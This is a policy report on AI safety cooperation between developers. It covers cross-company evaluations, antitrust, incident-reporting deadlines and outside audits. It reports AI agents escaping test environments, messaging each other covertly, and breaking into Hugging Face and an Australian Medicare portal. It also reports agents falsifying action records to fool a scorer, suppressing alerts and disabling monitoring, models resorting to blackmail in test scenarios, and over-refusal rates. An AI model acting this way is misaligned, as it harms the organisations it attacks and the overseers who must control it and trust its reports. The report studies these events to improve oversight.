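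*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. The researchers had an AI agent based on Claude play users in invented situations, starting from 250 prompts. Another Claude model scored misuse across roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, usually blind to which model it was judging. The researchers found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than they expected. In most cases a simple direct request was enough.

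OpenAI's reasoning model o3 performed about as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most of these tests. It was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, but did so in only about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In separate scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, o3 resorted to it 9% of the time and the smaller o4-mini 1%. The researchers had modified those scenarios for the two models, so the figures cannot be compared with Claude's.

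OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also tested the models in 13 scenarios designed to provoke scheming, such as lying about an impossible task. It ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

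OpenAI tried about 20 jailbreak techniques on 60 forbidden questions. The most useful result for information-sharing was that the Claude models were most vulnerable when a harmful request was phrased as a question about the past. The same technique worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and one of OpenAI's own examples shows it working on o4-mini. A flaw that one company finds in its own model can evidently exist in a competitor's too.

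Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its test program for Claude, and Bowman and colleagues think this is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using tools in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI checked its jailbreak test results by hand and concluded that mistakes by its automatic grader explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. The exercise therefore also revealed faults in the companies' testing methods, which a company is more likely to notice when it tries those methods on unfamiliar models.

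The exercise covered only models already on sale, and Anthropic could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought it more practical to publish the tests for anyone to run.

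The companies discussed a second round of tests. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would be legally binding. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would keep none of the other's data. Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations as continuing, whereas *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal died after reaching the contract stage. None of these reports describes a second round taking place, and the proposed tests would not have covered models in internal deployment.

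### Where competition law draws the line

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids certain agreements between competitors. The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that under Section 1 courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, without considering their benefits. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

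A safety agreement can look like a restriction on output. If competing developers agree not to release any model with a certain dangerous ability until better safeguards exist, customers get fewer products or get them later. Good intentions are a poor defence, as Holland & Knight illustrate with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. In that 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had banned competitive bidding among themselves because price competition would endanger public safety.

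The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary from October 2026, considers that statement a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques. It considers discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment more likely to raise such concerns.

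This creates a problem for the Forum's third category. A warning that a company's next model can plan a cyberattack may be the most valuable warning the company could send, but competitors would also learn from it how good an unreleased product is. The sender can reduce the risk by describing the danger and how to test for it, while leaving out the model's general performance and launch date.

US officials have not been keen on an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large developers could use the combination to keep out smaller ones. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit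 it.

They are probably right about vulnerabilities and threats. But official guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, and Mondaq notes that private parties could still sue. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a private lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of unlawfully agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The cybersecurity precedent also supports companies that want more than guidance, since Congress added a statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat information in 2015, the year after the agencies' statement.

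People have proposed several remedies:

- Written guidance on a defined exchange. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. This is the quickest route for vulnerabilities, but offers no immunity from private lawsuits.
- Government presence or mediation. Officials who attend the meetings can stop a discussion that strays into prices or launch dates. Their attendance does not make an unlawful agreement lawful, and it may discourage companies from admitting failures.
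- A narrow exemption or waiver. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for one. It would give the most certainty if Congress wrote it into law, but a badly drafted exemption could protect a cartel. Companies would need it mainly for agreements to slow down, which raise separate questions.
- A neutral intermediary, which collects reports, removes commercial details and passes on the rest. Companies can still break the law by reaching an agreement through a go-between.

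The Forum already acts as an intermediary, though it depends on its members for support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a new safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this clause might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, since the Accord is voluntary and private plaintiffs are not party to it.

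### What aviation and cybersecurity can teach

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never got the warning.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and issues alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

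Cybersecurity has information sharing and analysis centres, which began in the late 1990s and serve industries such as banking and electricity. A bank that notices an attack sends the centre technical details, such as the address of the attacker's server. The centre's staff check the details, remove the bank's name if asked, and pass them on so that other banks can block the same address. Each message has a label showing how widely recipients may share it.

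It is hard to prove how much either system helps. Flying became safer for many reasons, including better warning instruments and training, and nobody can count the crashes that an alert prevented. The Frontier Model Forum names aviation and nuclear energy as industries to learn from, but offers no evidence on what their reporting systems achieved. The TWA crash is good evidence that people can die when competitors don't share safety information, but it doesn't show how often a reporting system would prevent such deaths.

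The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Banks that share an attacker's address are all victims, while an AI company that reports a dangerous ability is describing its own product. Aviation's protection works because it covers the individual who made the mistake. The Forum's agreement is between companies, so an AI researcher who reports a failure over an employer's objections may lose their career. Airlines flying the same type of aircraft can apply the same fix, but a filter that stops a jailbreak in one AI model may fail in another.

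Two features would transfer well to AI companies. Reports should go to a body separate from the one that imposes penalties, and individual staff should be able to file them without their employer's permission.

### A worked case: one company finds a flaw that others probably share

Suppose a developer's own testers discover a sequence of questions that gets its model to help with a biological weapon. Nothing about the sequence depends on that particular model, so competitors' models are probably vulnerable too. A sensible procedure, with illustrative deadlines, would be:

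1. Within hours, confirm the flaw, limit who knows the details and search the company's records for anyone who has already used it. If somebody has, the company may have a duty to notify a government.
2. On the same day, send other developers a short notice of which safeguard fails, how serious it is and when details will follow. Forum members can receive it through the Forum. The company should contact non-members directly, because their users are equally exposed.
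3. Within about three days, once a temporary block is in place, send the method to named engineers at each company. A harmless substitute question lets them reproduce the failure without seeing dangerous answers. If attackers are already using the flaw, send the method at once, even if the sender's own model is still exposed.
4. Give the same material to a government testing institute, which can check the fixes and may have contacts at developers that the company does not know.
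5. Withhold the dangerous answers, customers' identities, training methods, and the abilities and launch dates of unreleased models. Each recipient should decide alone whether to delay a product.
6. Set a publication date in the first notice. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, has long given them 90 days. Publish earlier if everyone has fixed the problem or if it leaks.

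The main disagreement would be over the second and third steps. Waiting for a block protects the sender's users but leaves everyone else's exposed for longer, while sending the method immediately means more people have it before anyone has a defence. The short notice is a compromise that lets competitors start watching for trouble without learning the method.

Publishing a vulnerability is harder for AI models than for ordinary software, because a developer may need weeks to retrain a model, and nobody can recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded. The company should therefore publish a general description of the vulnerability and the fixes that worked, but keep the exact questions that expose it private while many people still use vulnerable models.

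The nearest public precedent is from the early work of the Frontier Model Forum, which helped notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. The Forum's announcement does not include the timing or what those firms did next.

### Signs that a channel exists only on paper

An outsider cannot read confidential warnings but can look for these signs:

- The rules are secret. If members have to send certain warnings by a deadline, publishing that duty would give nothing useful to an attacker. The Forum has published its categories and permitted uses, but no deadline.
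- The operator reports success without numbers. It could publish how many warnings it handled, the typical time from discovery to warning, and how many led to a fix, all without naming a company.
- Members share only what is already public or what hurts outsiders. Reports about attackers and copying are welcome, but a working channel would also carry members' own failures.
- Members learn about each other's accidents from the news. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hundreds attacked the company Hugging Face, as Holland & Knight recount. Other developers should be able to say when OpenAI warned them and what technical details they received.
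- Warnings go to policy staff who cannot change a model. Each member should have an engineer on call with the authority to act.
- A member can contribute nothing for a year and keep full access.
- Nobody has rehearsed. An operator could send a harmless test warning on a weekend and publish how long each member took to respond.

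## Reporting incidents to governments and the public

An incident report should reach the organisation whose computers an AI agent has broken into and the officials who have to protect others like it, because warnings between developers do not reach them. AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026. Developers mostly decided when the victims and the public heard about it, because the reporting laws in force covered few incidents that did not involve death or disaster.

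A complete reporting system has seven steps:

1. Define which events count, in words that an engineer on night duty could apply.
2. Detect them, by watching agents as they run and by keeping records that staff can search later.
3. Start a clock at a moment that an outsider can verify.
4. Notify an authority with the power to act, and whoever the AI system harmed.
5. Investigate, with outsiders involved in the worst cases.
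6. Publish what happened, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
7. Feed the lessons back. Name the safeguard that will change, who will change it and by when, then check that it did.

### Harm only, or near misses too

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), two require a death or injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth is the only kind that developers must report even if nobody is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring,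 outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how hard this definition is to apply. The attack injured nobody, so a duty to report would have depended on deception. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test. Lawyers could argue for weeks over whether that subverted "monitoring" and whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, so the wording would give little help to an engineer who has to decide within hours whether to report.

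Requiring reports only of actual harm keeps them few and serious, and spares staff from writing up every failed attempt by an agent to get past a restriction. However, near misses have the same causes as disasters and are much more common, so they offer more to learn from, which is why aviation's confidential reporting system collects them. A two-tier system would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Developers would file a full report on any serious harm and on any unauthorised access to somebody else's system, however small the damage. They would record each attempt that safeguards stopped in one line of a quarterly log. The extra work looks manageable. In November, California published OpenAI's own count of cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. There were just over 80, and one official could read that many short notices in a week.

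### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its agents attacked anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked alone started leaving each other messages on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Staff fixed the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

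Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

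OpenAI was therefore quick to disclose once it understood what had happened. It failed at detection, which a reporting deadline would not have fixed directly. The victim went to the authorities at least five days before OpenAI went public, but the developer should come forward first when it holds the records.

In another case, both the developer and the government failed to detect a breach when it happened. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found out only when it searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that deleted its records after 30 days could not have found the breach this way. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it.

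### When the clock should start

The reporting deadline can run from the incident, from its discovery, or from when the company has good reason to suspect it. Starting at the incident gives developers the strongest reason to monitor closely, because the longer they take to discover it, the less time they have to report it. But it also penalizes a careful company whose monitoring misses something subtle, since the company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

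Developers can always meet a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, but such a deadline rewards slow detection and lets them decide what counts as discovery. In late May, for example, some OpenAI employees saw the behaviour, but those in charge of security did not grasp what it meant. A law should therefore specify whose knowledge counts, and the sensible choice is anyone whose job includes monitoring the systems.

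Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. The legislature instead secured a 72-hour deadline, counted from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, if that comes before certainty. Counting from reasonable belief seems better, since certainty can take weeks. First reports will often lack detail and sometimes be wrong, but both states let developers amend them.

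The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules for reporting serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires their developers to report to the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these models, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets deadlines for developers that sign it. A first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution,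 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
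| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | The same |

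The starting point for the reporting deadline would have mattered for Anthropic too. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months had passed since the first breach, so a deadline counted from then would have expired long before. If the deadline ran from discovery, whether Anthropic met it would depend on when its staff first noticed, and the company holds the evidence for that date. Every report should therefore give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that a regulator can see which developers are slow to notice incidents.

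### The Medicare breach under each clock

The Medicare case is a good test of these deadlines because Australia's parliament published the correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline. On 18 June, US time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 or 84 days after the breach (depending on the time zone) and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

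OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI says the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The table applies each rule as if it had covered the breach and uses 12 August as the latest possible discovery date.

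| Rule | Would the breach have counted? | Clock starts | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not: no injury, no disaster and no known deception of OpenAI | 12 August at the latest | 27 August |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Almost certainly not: its definitions largely follow California's | 12 August at the latest | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice, five-day deadline | Doubtful: the harm was small and the model was internal | 12 August at the latest | 17 August |
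| A 15-day clock from the event, covering all unauthorised access (hypothetical) | Yes | 18 June | 3 July |

OpenAI's email would have missed every one of these deadlines, California's by two weeks and the hypothetical one by nearly ten. But whether the rules covered the breach matters more than the deadlines. The breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, yet none of the three real rules clearly required anyone to report it, so tightening California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made no difference.

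Authorities in California, New York and the EU might have received reports, but the reporting provisions of the two state laws also do not require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. That is probably their most serious omission, because the victim has to fix the vulnerability and check what else the agent accessed.

### Getting the notice to someone who can act

OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. Of the 98 days between the breach and the public announcement,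 OpenAI accounts for 84 and the Australian government for 14.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was right to criticise OpenAI's delay. But his own government took nine days to inform his office, which would have been dangerous in a worse incident even without OpenAI's delay. Governments need a contact point that someone monitors day and night, with a list of whom to call, and developers need to know it exists.

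The United States had no general federal duty to report such incidents in early December 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the leaders of President Trump's new AI task force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael of the defence department, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A warning from officials is weaker than a law, and the first official meeting discussed no new rules. However, the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

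A federal duty would give developers one place to report to and would cover companies outside California and New York. It would have to say explicitly that it covers hacking by a developer's own model, since a list of "breaches" and "hacking incidents" could easily be read as covering only attacks on the developer. Both state laws let officials accept a federal report in place of the state one only if the federal standard is at least as strict, so a weaker federal rule would leave the state duties in place unless Congress overrode them. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires developers who use the federal option to send the state a copy of their report.

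### Confidential or public

Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank and gives the victim time to fix its systems before other attackers learn of the weakness. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests and instead give the public an annual summary with names removed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary, and New York's is due a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary with enough detail to learn from may still identify the company, so officials will be tempted to cut the detail.

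Publishing incidents lets other possible victims check their own records and lets researchers look for patterns across companies. Left to themselves, developers have often been slow to publish. The Reuters report *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, carried by CNA, says that OpenAI and others often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework promising to err on the side of transparency. An Australian official's email, quoting news reports, gives the framework's deadlines as six business days for incidents ready to disclose and twelve for those needing minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, these deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August.

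Governments also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement", and ministers' staff worried that the company would announce it first. Neither party should have a veto over publication. A better rule would require the developer to tell the victim and the authority immediately, then publish when the victim has fixed the weakness or after a set period, perhaps 30 days, whichever comes first.

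Reports from people outside the company also help, because developers do not see every incident. Members of the public can file confidential reports through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

### What outside investigators could find out

OpenAI brought in outside investigators during its own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need around 194 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

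They concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Securing the answers better would therefore not have removed that motive.

The inquiry was more restricted than an official accident investigation would be. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned fixes. It therefore provides fairly good evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about why people at OpenAI missed the signs in May.

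METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst of them, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data.

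Finding the root cause matters because a narrow fix may last only days. In July OpenAI's staff closed one weakness and removed the agents' means of communication, but the agents had found another by 8 July. After the attack the company promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. In early October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An incident should stay open until somebody has tested the new safeguard against the original behaviour, preferably somebody who did not build it.

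### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. He accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission, and of creating a public nuisance through unsafe development and testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

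Bonta described that attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, the figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state that agents under test had escaped its control more than 80 times. Nobody has confirmed that each of these was a cyberattack. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to theVtechnical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At the time of this news coverage, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

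The state is seeking court orders, civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size, though a court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than these penalties. As reported, the claims concern unsafe testing and deceptive statements rather than a missed deadline under SB 53.

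### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

A company that has to report every incident it discovers may search less thoroughly for them. The events of 2026 give this objection some support. OpenAI searched its old records, although no reporting law clearly required it to, and found the Medicare breach. A prime minister then rebuked the company in public, and a state attorney general used OpenAI's own count of incidents against it. Other developers will have noticed these consequences. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, write that they knew a critical report might deter companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

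A safe harbour would make honest reporting less risky by protecting developers that report promptly from penalties based on the report itself. Europe has already taken a small step towards this. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but says it is doubtful whether this will hold in practice. The protection should not cover the conduct that caused the incident or claims by victims, since a company could then escape liability for reckless testing just by reporting the incident.

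Penalties for concealment can also encourage reporting, but the current ones are too low. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $5 million in lost business and legal fees, and that a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of coming out. Hiding it is cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $25 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for failing to report at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that the law classes as large. New York's cap rises to $3 million after a first violation, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, the $25 million threshold would fall to $5 million, so penalties and safe harbours work better together. Whistleblower protection also helps by making exposure more likely. SB 53 forbids retaliation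 against staff who report violations to the authorities, but it protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents.

These measures do not apply to a company that never looked for incidents, because it has concealed nothing. Monitoring should therefore be a duty in its own right. Developers would have to monitor agents that can act on outside systems, keep the records for at least a year and search them again whenever they learn of a new kind of misbehaviour. Auditors could then penalise missing records even where nobody can prove an incident. Storing the records of billions of runs would be expensive, and developers would object. But failing to monitor is also risky for them, because others can discover an incident, as Hugging Face did when it found the intruders without OpenAI's help.

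## Choosing what kind of outside check to use

A duty to monitor agents and keep records achieves little unless somebody outside the company checks that the developer does both. Outsiders can run four kinds of check, and each answers a different question:

- A test before release asks whether one model can do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold.
- A periodic risk assessment asks how much danger a whole company's AI poses at present, including models that only its staff use.
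- An embedded evaluation, by outsiders working inside the developer, asks what actually happened during training and internal use.
- An audit asks whether the company met a stated standard, or whether a specific safety claim is true.

| Check | Access it needs | Time and rough cost | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The model, ideally with its safeguards switched off and its reasoning visible | Days to a few months; perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 | Competent testers could not get the dangerous behaviour out of this version | Other versions, internal models, and what better tools would bring out |
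| Periodic company assessment | The best internal models, and information on how staff use and monitor them | Months, then again each round; probably $1 million or more | The company's AI posed no more than a stated risk during the period | Anything that changed later or that the company did not supply |
| Embedded evaluation | Checkpoints, training data, internal systems and staff | Weeks to months; about two person-years for a team of six over four months | The claim survived people who could follow up what they found | Areas outside the agreed scope |
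| Audit | Whatever evidence the standard calls for | A few weeks to continuous; $300,000 to several million dollars a year | The company met the standard, at a stated level of confidence | Whether the standard is strict enough |

The dollar figures are Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates for audits of different depths, which they called very uncertain. The figures apply only approximately to the first two checks. Apollo Research planned the team of six for its pilot at OpenAI, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

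An audit can find a claim unsupported without showing that it is false. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that much of the evidence was internal, including Anthropic's own test suites and a staff survey, and that the public saw only summaries. Anthropic could still have been right about the risk. A regulator should respond to such a finding by demanding more evidence, and should decide in advance what the company may do in the meantime.

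### How much the evaluator can see

An evaluator with access only to outputs sends the model prompts and reads its answers. This is "black-box" access, and it is roughly what any customer has. A deeper level adds the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it writes while working through a problem, and the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further. An evaluator might fine-tune a model to stop it refusing requests, then see what it can do. The deepest level includes the model's weights, its training data and the company's records. (Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues include raw reasoning in their lowest level of audit.)

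*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving evaluators more than a model's outputs. An evaluator who sees only outputs has to guess which prompts will make the model fail, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. An evaluator with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make failure more likely, and so find failures that guessing would miss. They can also examine the model's internal activity for the cause of a behaviour, and fine-tune the model to expose abilities that safety training has hidden. Documentation, training data and the company's own test results show evaluators where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing that.

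*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access gives direct evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, lets an auditor repeat a test cheaply and exposes fewer secrets. These are good reasons to require it everywhere. The paper also claims that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, which is much harder to accept now that models can recognise tests.

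The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes less access than showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a replica of a bank's network, the evaluator needs nothing more to prove that it can. If it fails, the evaluator still has to rule out poor tools, safety training that hides the ability, and deliberate underperformance. Deeper access is therefore most valuable when a company wants to cite a test as evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

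### What separates one assurance level from the next

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Main evidence | Time and rough cost | What it can catch | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company says |
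| AAL-2, moderate | Deeper model access; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; staff ignoring written policy | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models and records; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That nobody has tampered with the monitoring |
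| AAL-4, very high | Checks on the hardware itself; several independent teams; surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on the company's statements. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by rerunning a sample of the company's tests and confirming that the model being examined is the one in use. An audit at either level can find mistakes but is unlikely to find fraud. AAL-3 makes fraud much harder because the auditor decides where to look and stays for years. AAL-4 is for parties that expect each other to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

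In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art.

The scale is useful because it forces an auditor to state what they did not verify. But it is based on reasoning about what each kind of access makes possible, not on measured detection rates. A developer and an auditor could start measuring these rates by planting a few harmless faults, such as a missing approval or a deleted test result, and counting how many the audit team finds.

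### METR's Frontier Risk Report

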